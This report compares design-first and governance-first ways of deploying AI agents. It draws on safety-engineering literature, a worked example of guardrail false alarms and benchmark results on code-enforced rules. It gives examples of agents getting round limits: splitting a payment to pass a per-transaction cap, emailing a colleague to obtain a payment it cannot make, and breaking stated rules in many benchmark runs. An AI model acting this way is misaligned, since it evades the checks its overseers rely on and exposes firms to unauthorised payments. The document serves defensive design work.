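# Governance-first and design-first approaches to deploying AI agents

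## What the two approaches claim

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which read or change things outside the model. Organisations limit agents partly through system design, which determines what actions are possible by setting the agent's task, tools, permissions, data and environment. They also use controls, which detect, judge, block, record or correct actions the agent can attempt. Controls are part of governance, which means the policies, decision rights, approvals, monitoring, audit and assurance an organisation uses to direct and check its agents. Assurance is evidence, often from someone independent, that a system meets stated requirements. Almost every deployment involves both design and governance, but practitioners disagree about which should come first and whether good governance can make up for design decisions that nobody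 made.

### An invoice agent

Microsoft sells an agent that handles suppliers' invoices inside Business Central, its business-management software. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent watches a mailbox, picks up emails with PDF attachments, extracts the text, matches each invoice to a known vendor, suggests accounting details and prepares a draft for a human supervisor. If no vendor matches, the supervisor can tell the agent to create one. The language model moves through the same screens an employee uses and chooses each step from what it finds there, rather than following a hardcoded sequence. This lets it use a firm's custom fields and try to fix entries that the software rejects.

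Some limits on this agent are part of its design. An administrator assigns permissions that limit what it can read and change. The agent cannot approve vendors, so a vendor record it creates stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Other limits are controls. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* lists mandatory human approval before a draft becomes a purchase invoice, a timeline of every step the agent took, and a way for users to stop a task midway.

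The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies, describes a looser design for similar work. In its hypothetical case, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert fires because the agent had permission to do everything the attacker does, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under the trusted agent's identity.

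### The design-first case

A design-first organisation decides an agent's task, its authority and which failures are acceptable, then chooses controls for the remaining risk. Jeff Whatcott (2026) states this position most directly in *Why Companies Are Deploying AI Agents Backwards*. He argues that firms should define the agent's job, its authority, the consequence of failure and the triggers for escalation to a person before deploying it. The firms he observes instead turn the agent on, watch what it does, and add policies, approval gates and logging afterwards. He gives no figures for how common this pattern is. He also has a stake in the matter, as a partner at Seampoint, an advisory firm that helps organisations decide where to delegate work to AI, according to its *About Us* page.

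Whatcott argues that a control plane, the software layer that checks and records agents' actions as they run, can cap spending, require approvals and keep a log. But somebody must first decide how high the cap should be, which actions need approval and what a reviewer should reject. Suppose the invoice agent books one invoice in two hundred to the wrong account. Monitoring can reveal that rate, but a finance director still has to decide whether it is tolerable, whether it would also be tolerable for suppliers' bank details, and who answers for the errors. Whatcott therefore holds that no control plane can settle whether to delegate a workflow at all, how serious the consequences may be, which people are accountable, or what counts as acceptable failure.

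He wants the answers in writing before anyone compares products. For each task, the firm should record whether the agent may act alone, act with human review or never act. It should also list the systems and data the agent can reach, the actions it can take and the events that send a case to a person, and say how it will verify the agent's work. Otherwise the vendor makes these choices. A start-up that offers to automate invoice reconciliation has already picked the task and implied a level of oversight, based on assumptions about the customer that may be wrong. A free feature inside existing software gets even less scrutiny, although that software may hold live financial data.

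*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, an academic article, supports part of this reasoning. It treats agentic AI as a delegation problem and warns against giving an agent authority because it appears competent, since its ability can vary from one step of a workflow to the next. An agent that reads invoices accurately may still assign them to the wrong accounts.

The law-firm blog Data Protection Report, whose writers advise organisations on such matters, argues for a stricter version than Whatcott's. It wants developers to fix an agent's behaviours, workflows and tool use in ordinary code, and compares governance added afterwards to a Band-Aid. But an invoice agent with a fully fixed workflow could no longer work out for itself how to handle a firm's custom fields. Whatcott's version allows that flexibility and accepts that agents need supervision at runtime.

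### The governance-first case

A governance-first organisation deploys agents mainly because it trusts the governance and controls around them. The best argument for this approach is that nobody can fully specify an agent's behaviour in advance. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, explains that conventional security assumes engineers can define acceptable behaviour before release and use tests to decide whether a system is ready. An agent assembles its behaviour at runtime from model outputs, retrieved text, tool results, memory and often vague instructions, so no bounded set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour in new combinations of these inputs.

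Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) make the point more formally in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. Two of the three work at Kyvvu, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. The paper represents a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes next and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would break a rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the earlier steps, so it can stop an agent from sending email altogether but cannot block email only after the agent has read a confidential database. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

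Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives the example of a firm that caps each transaction at $1,000. When asked to pay $5,000, the agent makes five transfers of $1,000, each of which passes the check. Forrester, an analyst firm that sells advice to technology buyers, uses the case to argue for judging whole sequences of actions.

Another argument for putting governance first concerns how many agents firms have and where they get them. Gartner (2025), which also sells such advice, forecast that 40 per cent of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 per cent in August 2025. BCG, a consultancy with clients in this market, describes business units adopting agents from several vendors while employees build their own, all under inconsistent rules. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who work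 for the vendor Aurite AI, add in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that anyone who can call an API can create an agent, so a firm has to discover its agents before it can govern them. They call governing agents a runtime problem and "not a build-time problem". On this view, a careful design process for each agent comes too late or never happens, and only common rules and monitoring reach every agent. The six cyber agencies, which have nothing to sell, likewise call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", though they also write that security begins at the design stage.

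Bought software supports the governance-first approach less than it first appears to, because a firm that cannot redesign a vendor's agent may also be unable to intercept its actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) relies on the agent's runtime exposing seven points at which outside software can intervene, and acknowledges that a runtime exposing only one provides a fraction of the protection. Whatever the law says about dividing duties with the vendor, the buyer still has some design choices, such as leaving the feature off or granting it fewer permissions.

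Unforeseen behaviour is a harder problem for the design-first side. Its reply is that a designer need not predict what an agent will try if the agent lacks the means to do harm, but this fails when harm comes from a combination of steps that are each legitimate. Sometimes a better design still solves the problem. Forrester describes process software that ties payment to the invoice's ID and allows one process per ID, so the agent gains nothing by splitting the work, whatever its plan. This works because someone could state the forbidden outcome beforehand. A complete list of forbidden combinations is much less plausible for an agent that researches and writes reports across many databases, so the case for runtime checks is stronger there.

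### Governance by design

A middle position is that common controls are needed but should be built into the system from the start. Bain, a consultancy that sells work of this kind, argues in a 2026 brief that intake assessments and review boards do not scale to hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. It wants controls in the platform's control plane, "written as code rather than policy", so that they apply to every agent every time. Bain's *Governance, Trust, and the Data Foundation* asks for governance "designed in lockstep with architecture". Bain wants each agent to have its own identity, a job description with explicit limits, and the minimum permissions for its task (least privilege). It also wants each agent to run in a sealed environment with caps on spending and running time, and a person to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions.

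*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) calls this idea by its usual name, governance by design, and defines it as control that becomes a property of the system instead of a discipline imposed on users. It adds that such a safeguard works only if the agent cannot reach the same result without passing through it.

Building controls early answers the complaint about retrofitting but only part of Whatcott's main objection, because a platform can still make every agent follow a job description that nobody thought through. Bain partly addresses this by telling firms to start where actions are reversible, the process has a clear owner and failures would not cause severe harm. This is design-first advice, although Bain presents it as governance.

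### Separating design from control

The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026), a case study of one engineer building software with coding agents, defines governance broadly enough to cover both approaches. It divides governance mechanisms into controls, which detect or contain failures, and architecture, which eliminates failures by construction. Kaptein and colleagues call access control a governance mechanism even though it removes actions outright. Chen and colleagues regard agent security as an architecture problem, but they use the term "decisive controls" for capability design and isolation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) places granular permissions under the theme of governing agentic AI, and the experts consulted for it ranked permission frameworks third in importance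 among AI security priorities. Counting such papers as support for governance or for design would mostly measure differences in vocabulary. Several of these authors disclose that their companies could profit from the recommendations.

A more useful test is whether a measure removes the agent's ability to take an action or responds when the agent attempts it. If an invoice agent has no payment tool, it cannot pay anyone, so the safeguard is design even if the firm's documents call it a policy. A supervisor's review of proposed payments is a control, even if the approval screen was in the first version of the product. Some descriptions lack the detail needed to apply this test. For example, Microsoft states that its agent never posts invoices to the accounts without explicit human approval. That safeguard is design if the agent's permissions exclude posting, and a control if the agent is permitted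 to post but waits for a person to approve.

Some measures have features of both approaches. A guardrail is a runtime check on an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. A symbolic guardrail is written as a fixed rule in code, so a forbidden call always fails. It responds to an attempt but makes the forbidden action impossible. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends such rules for agents with a narrow field of work, but says some requirements still need a model's judgement. Forrester's one-process-per-invoice rule and a gateway that withholds a credential are similar cases.

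It helps to ask what happens if such a measure is removed. Without a symbolic guardrail, the forbidden call goes through because the tool behind it still works, whereas an agent that never had the tool still can't make the call. The guardrail therefore resembles design while it is running but a control when it fails. This difference matters because safety engineers rank removing a hazard above guarding against it.

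### Replacement, addition and harm

The dispute contains three separate questions: whether controls can replace design, whether they add to it, and whether they can make a deployment worse. Whatcott answers no to the first, yes to the second and sometimes to the third. Researchers can show that controls add something by giving an agent a guardrail and counting the harmful actions the guardrail stops. They would have to compare a loosely designed agent under strong controls with a tightly designed agent under few to show that controls can replace design.

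Runtime governance could cause harm in at least two ways. Whatcott writes that a thick layer of it "makes the shortcut feel responsible", so managers skip an analysis they would otherwise have done. Kaptein and colleagues, who favour runtime governance, warn that constraints can push an agent onto paths that nobody anticipated. An experiment on agents alone would miss the effect on managers.

Critics often call controls brittle. The word is useful only if brittleness has observable signs. A safeguard is brittle if it works in expected cases but fails sharply, stops or gets bypassed when conditions change a little.

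| Sign | What an observer can count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost legitimate work | Proper tasks that the agent no longer completes | The Payables Agent skips any email with more than ten attachments |
| False blocks | Permitted actions that a check rejects | A fraud filter stops a genuine invoice because the supplier has moved office (hypothetical) |
| Users switching a control off | Checks that staff disable or skip | Payables Agent users can skip the email verification step to save time |
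| Failure under changed conditions | Wrong decisions after a change in tools, data or permissions | A system relies on an approval stored at start-up that should no longer apply |
| Stoppage when the control fails | Work halted by an outage in the check itself | A policy server goes down and every agent action meets a refusal |

Lost work and false blocks overlap, but they can have different causes. The ten-attachment limit causes lost work without a false block, because Microsoft set the agent's scope narrowly. A person can still enter the excluded invoices by hand. Designs can also be brittle. An example is the stored approval in the table, which the six cyber agencies' guidance lists among design and configuration risks.

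Stoppages can also be deliberate. Oswal and Cadeddu propose checks that refuse all actions when the checking software is down, and they list the resulting denials as a drawback of their architecture. For a payment agent, stopping for an afternoon may well do less harm than running unchecked for that time, but someone has to make that judgement for each task.

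## Theory: when a control can make up for a weak design

A control can make up for a weak design if it reliably stops the harmful actions the design permits and the organisation can bear the burden it imposes. Engineers and social scientists debated when this is possible long before AI agents existed, mostly for chemical plants, nuclear power and shared computers. They argued from cases and logic more than from measurements, so their conclusions apply to agents only where the same premises hold.

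### Removing a hazard before guarding against it

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls", where "controls" includes changes to the design. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, puts eliminating the hazard first and substituting something safer second. Engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation come third, followed by administrative controls such as training and job rotation, and then personal protective equipment. The first three levels rank higher because they protect workers without much human interaction, while the last two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors.

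Withholding the payment tool from an invoice agent would be elimination. Letting the agent write drafts instead of final records would be substitution. A fixed spending cap in the payment software would be an engineering control, and a rule that a supervisor must approve each payment would be an administrative one. An automatic check therefore ranks above human approval, although both are controls in the sense used for agents. The ranking depends on how much people have to keep doing for the measure to work. EU law ranks measures for high-risk AI systems in a similar order.

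The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz applied the same idea to plant design. His *Inherently Safer Plants* recommends using less of a hazardous material, replacing it with a safer one, using it in a less hazardous form, or eliminating the dangerous equipment or operation. Engineers began to study this approach systematically after a vapour cloud explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974. Ten years later a toxic intermediate chemical leaked at Bhopal in India. Kletz observes that storing many such chemicals was convenient but not essential, and that many companies cut their stocks drastically after the accident. An agent's standing access to a whole ledger can also be convenient but not essential.

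Kletz uses fire to compare kinds of protection. A water spray works only if someone or something turns it on and the valves open. Fire insulation needs no activation, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A non-flammable material removes the possibility of fire. In *Inherently Safer Design*, Hendershot (2012) sorts safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural. He calls inherent and passive measures the most robust and reliable, but says a plant needs all four kinds.

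The basic reasoning also applies to agents, because a model cannot misuse a tool it does not have. However, neither NIOSH nor Kletz quantifies how much better the higher-ranked measures perform. Unlike a chemical, an agent may also look for another way to get the same result. For example, an agent without a payment tool might email a colleague to request the payment.

### Limiting access and checking every request

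*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the classic text in computer security, treats limits on access and checks on access as parts of one mechanism. Its eight design principles for shared computers include least privilege, the minimum-permissions rule that Bain recommends for agents, and complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

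For agents, least privilege is mainly design and complete mediation is a control, and each depends on the other. An agent's privilege limits aren't enforced unless something checks its calls against them. But a checker that examines every call will still approve harmful ones if the agent holds broad privileges, as in the six cyber agencies' procurement example. Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that least privilege makes audits easier, because fewer programs could have been responsible for a misuse.

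Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, concerns the effects of designers' mistakes. Suppose an invoice agent may use only the tools on an approved list. If the designer forgets a tool, legitimate work stops and somebody soon complains. If the list instead names forbidden tools, a forgotten entry lets a harmful call through, perhaps without anyone noticing. The approved list may be more brittle, but its errors are easier to find.

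Saltzer and Schroeder also considered whether a reliable record of a breach could replace measures that prevent one. They compared this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the papers, but the damaged cabinet shows that someone broke in. They wrote that computer systems rarely took this approach, because it was hard to guarantee that anyone would discover a breach, and a clever attacker could undo the damage and alter the records. Better-protected logs are harder to alter, but they do not bring back money that an agent has paid out, so audit is a better substitute for prevention where the organisation can reverse the action.

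"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" offers its principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Least privilege also assumes that somebody knows what the job is. An airline can let reservation clerks book seats and limit the passenger list to boarding staff because it has defined both jobs. A manager who asks an agent to "sort out this supplier's complaint" has not specified which records or powers the task needs.

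### People as the remaining safeguard

Organisations often give a human supervisor the cases that the designers could not resolve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this practice in process plants and on flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observes that designers who consider operators unreliable will automate whatever they can and leave the operators an arbitrary collection of other tasks, perhaps with little thought for how people will manage them. Whatcott makes a similar complaint about firms that add human approval to an agent without deciding what the reviewer should reject.

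One leftover task is monitoring. Citing earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge reports that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Another leftover task is taking over in an emergency. Skills fade without use, so the operator is likely to be out of practice when the plant behaves strangely.

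If a company automates decisions because human judgement is inadequate, it is also unclear how a human monitor should decide which of the computer's decisions to accept, a task Bainbridge calls impossible.

This last argument applies only to some agents. Many firms use agents to save labour on work that employees can already do well. A bookkeeper, for example, can judge whether an invoice belongs in a particular account. Software can also pause while the bookkeeper thinks, unlike an aircraft in flight. But careful checking may use up much of the labour that the agent saved. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

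The vigilance argument is stronger for agents that rarely do anything harmful. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct invoices has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Bainbridge's remedies include automatic alarms, practice for operators, and systems whose failures are obvious. If a plant can fail within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. Supervision cannot make up for the design if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, and she says such a plant should not be built.

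### Safeguards that cause new failures

Adding controls can also make a system harder to understand. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), after the 1979 accident at the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argues that some systems combine complex interactions with tight coupling, meaning that a disturbance in one part quickly affects others. Small failures in these systems then combine in ways that nobody anticipated and that operators cannot understand in time. He accepts that safety systems and training help, but writes that "the complexity of systems outruns all controls".

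Sometimes the safeguard itself causes the accident. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked coolant flow, and part of the core melted. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl as another case, because tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow also shows how warnings come to be ignored. Alarms always outnumber accidents, so operators learn to treat them as insignificant or faulty. US utilities sent the nuclear regulator about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them. After an incident at an Ohio plant in 1977, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that operators had reduced emergency cooling too early. The manufacturer had still not told all its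 customers when operators at Three Mile Island did the same thing. Perrow accepts one manager's explanation that the warning had simply received low priority, so an organisation can fail to act on a warning even when it follows its reporting procedures.

Controls can also make people complacent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the political scientist Scott Sagan examined why extra guards at US nuclear facilities might reduce security. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* describes three mechanisms. In common-mode error, one cause defeats several safeguards together. In social shirking, each guard relies on the others. In overcompensation, an organisation takes more risks because it feels protected, as a manager might by giving an agent wider permissions because it has a guardrail.

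The evidence for these mechanisms is limited. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism produces the effect under chosen assumptions, but not how often real organisations suffer from it. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reports some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that similar side effects occurred at American plants. He nevertheless replies that such arguments only show the need to think carefully about the size of a guard force, since more guards could still improve security substantially. Likewise, a second guardrail on an agent may well help even if it has side effects.

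*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts Perrow's criticism of redundant safety devices but argues that redundancy is the only engineering solution he considers. Engineers can also eliminate hazards, remove unnecessary complexity and loosen the connections between parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the airspace into sectors with limited handovers and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers can correct a mistake before it causes harm. A firm could similarly hold an agent's payments in a batch until the next morning, which would slow the work but give a human reviewer or an automatic check time to act.

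Perrow's argument is therefore a stronger objection to adding more controls than to good design. It still applies to design, though, because he thinks no designer can anticipate everything that could happen in a complex, tightly coupled system.

### How varied a control needs to be

Cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms, gives a mathematical limit on what a control can do. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. Each row is a possible disturbance, and each column is a response open to the regulator. The disturbance sets the row, and the regulator then chooses a column.

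Suppose that no column contains the same outcome twice. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. To get the same outcome in each new row, it has to pick a column it has not yet used. Once it has used them all, the next row must produce a new outcome. Nine disturbances and three responses therefore leave at least three outcomes. Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety. If *V* stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law is

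*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses).

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the common, stronger claim that a control must have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs the system, because it leaves out buffering, the variety that a system absorbs without any active response. Ashby also allows for buffering. If each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to *r*/(*kc*). He contrasts a tortoise, whose shell handles many kinds of blow in the same way, with an unarmoured fencer, who has to watch and parry every move.

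An agent's stop button has only one response, but it can produce the same outcome for thousands of different harmful actions, which is that the agent does nothing. This breaks Ashby's condition that outcomes never repeat in a column, so the law does not require a more complicated button. But the button also stops legitimate work. A control that must block harm and let good work continue has to tell the two apart, and this gets harder as the agent can attempt more kinds of action. Removing unnecessary tools reduces the variety the control must handle. A sandbox works more like the tortoise's shell, because it is an isolated environment that limits the effects of whatever the agent does.

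Ashby writes that the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment", because it describes possible arrangements of a table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" that suggests one strategy among several for designing controllers. The law therefore cannot show that a particular guardrail is too simple. That requires working out which actions the agent can attempt and how each of the guardrail's responses affects them.

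### What design leaves unsettled

The older literature gives good reasons to keep controls even around a careful design. One is that designers make mistakes and overlook things. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) accepts that people will inevitably discover some hazards only while a system is running. Bainbridge says designer errors can be a major source of operating problems, but notes that researchers rarely publish data on them because the figures are hard to interpret.

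Designers can still limit harm without predicting its cause. Dulac and colleagues point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink. Similarly, a firm can give an invoice agent an account with only a small balance. The agent can then lose no more than that balance, whether the cause is a forged invoice, a software fault or a bad decision by the model.

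With general-purpose agents, even the boundaries of the job are uncertain. Chen and colleagues add that conventional security assumes authority is delegated clearly and stably. But an agent's authority passes from the user through the model, its memory and its tools, and the user's intention may change along the way. They compare the agent to a partly trusted human delegate, whose principal should limit the delegate's authority and be ready to recover when something goes wrong. Limiting authority is a design measure, while recovery depends on detection and correction, so open-ended work gives a firm a reason to invest in both limits and recovery.

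Designs also decay when people change them. Kletz describes a new chemical plant that copied an old one except that its floors were ten feet apart instead of eight. The extra two feet stopped a flow that depended on convection, and the new plant was less efficient. An agent's design can fail in a similar way if an employee adds a tool that can send payments, not knowing that the agent was safe only because it had no way to send them.

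Hendershot writes that nobody can defeat an inherent safety feature without changing the process itself. This is less reassuring in software, where teams may change the process every week. Regular audits of permissions and tools can catch such changes, and so support the design, by checking that its limits still exist. This is a different job from catching harmful actions as they happen.

Some dangerous powers are necessary for the work. Hendershot gives the example of petrol, which is useful because it burns. Similarly, an agent that pays suppliers must be able to send money. A safer alternative may also work less well. Kletz notes that engineers can purify helium with silica gel instead of carbon. Silica gel cannot take part in an explosion, but it is less efficient. Hendershot also warns that a change that reduces one hazard can increase another.

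Designers may still have room to remove powers that nobody has examined. In a 1978 passage that Hendershot quotes, Kletz says that engineers had usually accepted whatever stock of hazardous material a design called for without consciously considering its size. He thought they would often succeed in reducing it once they tried. A firm could likewise check which powers an agent needs when it has inherited an employee's full account. Controls would then have to cover the powers that the work requires.

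### The running cost of controls

A control that works still costs money every month. In *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) compare part of this cost to technical debt, the later cost of shortcuts taken while building software. They say agentic technical debt accumulates when a team patches together prompts, tools, memory and policies faster than it can validate them. They distinguish this debt from a "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of keeping an agent's variable behaviour within acceptable bounds.

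The tax includes evaluation, monitoring, retries, escalation to people, delays, computing costs, security work, and retesting whenever the model or its tools change. Hydari and colleagues add up these costs for a workflow over a period and divide by the number of completed transactions. A manager can then see whether the cost per transaction is rising.

In the paper's example, an insurer used separate agents for car, home and life policies and ran them one after another. Each handover added delay and another place for the process to fail, and a change to one agent could require retesting the whole chain. Running the agents in parallel might fix this with less work than adding another prompt or check. The paper also describes teams that keep adding instructions such as "do not promise refunds" until nobody can safely edit the prompt. It recommends moving some of these instructions into fixed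 rules in code.

Hydari and colleagues think that debt increases the tax, which is a reason to improve the design early. They also say that some tax remains even without debt because model behaviour still varies, so a well-designed agent will still need some evaluation and monitoring. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measured costs, so a firm can't use it to estimate how soon a redesign would pay for itself. One of the three authors works for an AI company, Ejento AI. NIOSH makes a comparable claim about workplaces, where engineering controls can cost more at first but tend to be cheaper to operate over time. For a short trial with few transactions, a firm might reasonably accept more manual checking.

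### A worked example with false alarms

In an invented example, an agent makes 100,000 tool calls a month, and 100 of them are harmful. A control catches 90 per cent of the harmful calls, so 10 pass. The firm adds a second control that also catches 90 per cent, and either control can block a call. If their misses are independent, the second catches 9 of the 10 calls that the first missed, and 1 passes. If the two controls share 8 of their 10 misses, those 8 calls pass.

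The two controls could plausibly miss the same problems if, for instance, they use similar models or rely on the same misleading document. This is Sagan's common-mode error. People often multiply the two miss rates to show the value of several layers, but the result is correct only when the misses are independent. Whether human reviewers and automated checks miss the same things has to be measured.

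Now suppose the firm keeps only the first control and redesigns the agent so that 80 of the 100 harmful calls become impossible. The control catches 18 of the remaining 20, and 2 pass. The redesign does better than adding a second control that shares 8 misses with the first, but slightly worse than adding a fully independent one. To match the redesign, a second control must catch at least 8 of the 10 harmful calls that the first misses. The firm cannot tell from the second control's average catch rate of 90 per cent whether it can do so.

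The comparison changes if each control also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the legitimate calls it examines. The agent makes 99,900 legitimate calls, so one control raises 999 false alarms along with its 90 true ones, and about 8 per cent of its alarms are real. After the redesign, the control still raises 999 false alarms but only 18 true ones, so fewer than 2 per cent are real. The agent is safer, but the person who investigates the alarms has a more tedious job and more reason to dismiss the next one.

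The firm can cut false alarms to about 50 by sending the control only 5,000 consequential calls, such as those that change records or move money. Roughly a quarter of all alarms are then real. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the monthly work falls from about 91 hours with the original design to less than 6. A simpler permission check can still cover every call, as complete mediation requires.

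| Arrangement | Harmful calls that pass | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One control | 10 | 90 | 999 |
| Two controls, independent misses | 1 | 99 | 999 to 1,998 |
| Two controls, 8 shared misses | 8 | 92 | 999 to 1,998 |
| Redesign, one control on all calls | 2 | 18 | 999 |
| Redesign, one control on 5,000 calls | 2 | 18 | About 50 |

The range for two controls depends on how often they wrongly block the same calls. A firm could avoid most of these false alarms by blocking a call only when both controls flag it. If the controls' errors are independent, this rule would leave about 10 false alarms but let 19 harmful calls through.

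Design and control affect each other's value. Without any control, the redesign prevents 80 harmful calls a month. With one control already in place, it prevents only 8 more, because the control would have caught the other 72. The redesign also makes the control's alarms less informative if the control still examines every call, but more informative if it examines only consequential ones. A firm that assesses the two separately could overestimate their combined benefit or miss a cheap improvement.

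These results depend on the assumption that all harmful calls are equally serious, although one fraudulent payment may matter more than fifty misfiled invoices. They also depend on the control catching 90 per cent of the harmful calls that remain after the redesign. If the redesign removes only calls that the control would have caught anyway, 10 harmful calls still pass, whereas none pass if it removes all 10 that the control misses.

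The final arrangement assumes that all 20 remaining harmful calls are among the 5,000 that the control examines. If 4 are elsewhere, they pass unchecked, and the expected number of harmful calls that get through rises from 2 to between 5 and 6. The example also assumes that the agent attempts each harmful action only once. If it can try ten variations, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, at least one gets through about 65 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts don't help the agent if the design has made the action impossible.

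Finally, the example assumes that a reviewer stays equally attentive whatever the mix of true and false alarms, which Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt. It also assumes that the redesign removes no legitimate work. Whether that is true depends on the task: if the redesign prevented 2,000 useful calls a month, it would prevent more legitimate work than the original control did with its 999 false blocks.

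## Experiments on guardrails and restricted designs

Researchers test a safeguard by running an agent on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, with and without the safeguard. They count the agent's harmful actions and measure its utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks it completes, to see whether the safeguard also prevents legitimate work. The tasks take place in simulated banks, airlines and offices, so the results help compare safeguards but cannot show how often deployed agents cause harm.

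### Rules that code can enforce

Code can enforce a requirement only if somebody has stated it precisely. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, reviews 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and finds that 68 of them (85 per cent) state no requirement that an observer could verify. Of these, 49 give the agent no rules, and the other 19 give only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without explaining what that covers. The scoring can then be inconsistent. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to reject a question about whether a sales lead is qualified, because answering would violate privacy, but to answer an almost identical question in another task. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that an agent will follow a firm's own rules.

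The researchers then examined the rules for three simulated agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. The airline and car benchmarks came with written rules, but the researchers had language models write plausible rules for the medical one. Symbolic guardrails, the fixed rules in code, could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 per cent: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. About 95 per cent of the enforceable requirements needed only a simple check, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on the ticket.

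The remaining requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. The airline's agent, for example, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code cannot reliably tell whether a customer has asked. The researchers suggest that a firm could block compensation until the customer types exactly that word. Turning a judgement into a fixed rule in this way may make it enforceable but too rigid. The agent would turn away a customer who asks for "some money back".

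### The airline rule in practice

Another airline rule forbids the agent to cancel a booking if the customer has already flown any part of it. In the original benchmark, this rule appears only in the agent's instructions. When a customer asks to cancel such a booking, the model has to find the rule among dozens of others, look up the flights, compare the dates and refuse. If it mistakenly calls the cancellation tool, the tool cancels the booking without checking the rule.

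If the tool includes a check, the model can still make the same mistake, but the booking will not change. When the model calls the tool, the code detects that a flight has already been flown and returns an error explaining the rule. The model can then explain the refusal to the customer or look for a permitted alternative.

The researchers measured how such checks affected all three agents. Every agent had the full rules in its instructions, whether or not the code also included checks. The table gives the results for the original tasks.

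| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks in place, no run broke an enforceable rule, but this was guaranteed because the experiment counted only violations that the checks block. Without the checks, agents that had the rules only as instructions broke them in 20 to 78 per cent of runs across all the settings, including some with hostile users.

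Utility rose in every row, which is evidence against the common worry that strict rules make agents less useful. The increase was statistically significant for the car and medical tests but not for the airline test, where GPT-5 completed only one more task out of 50. After reading the agents' transcripts, the researchers suggest that error messages help because a blocked agent learns what went wrong and tries something else. Part of the airline gain may also come from the scoring. Some simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so an agent may succeed only by refusing.

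Moving from GPT-4o to the stronger GPT-5 also cut violations in the airline test, from 52 to 20 per cent, although the researchers could not classify another 10 per cent of GPT-5's runs. The change nearly doubled the completion rate, a much larger gain than the checks produced. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably break fewer rules. A firm that cannot tolerate even one wrong cancellation would still have reason to add the check, since it costs little and works with any model.

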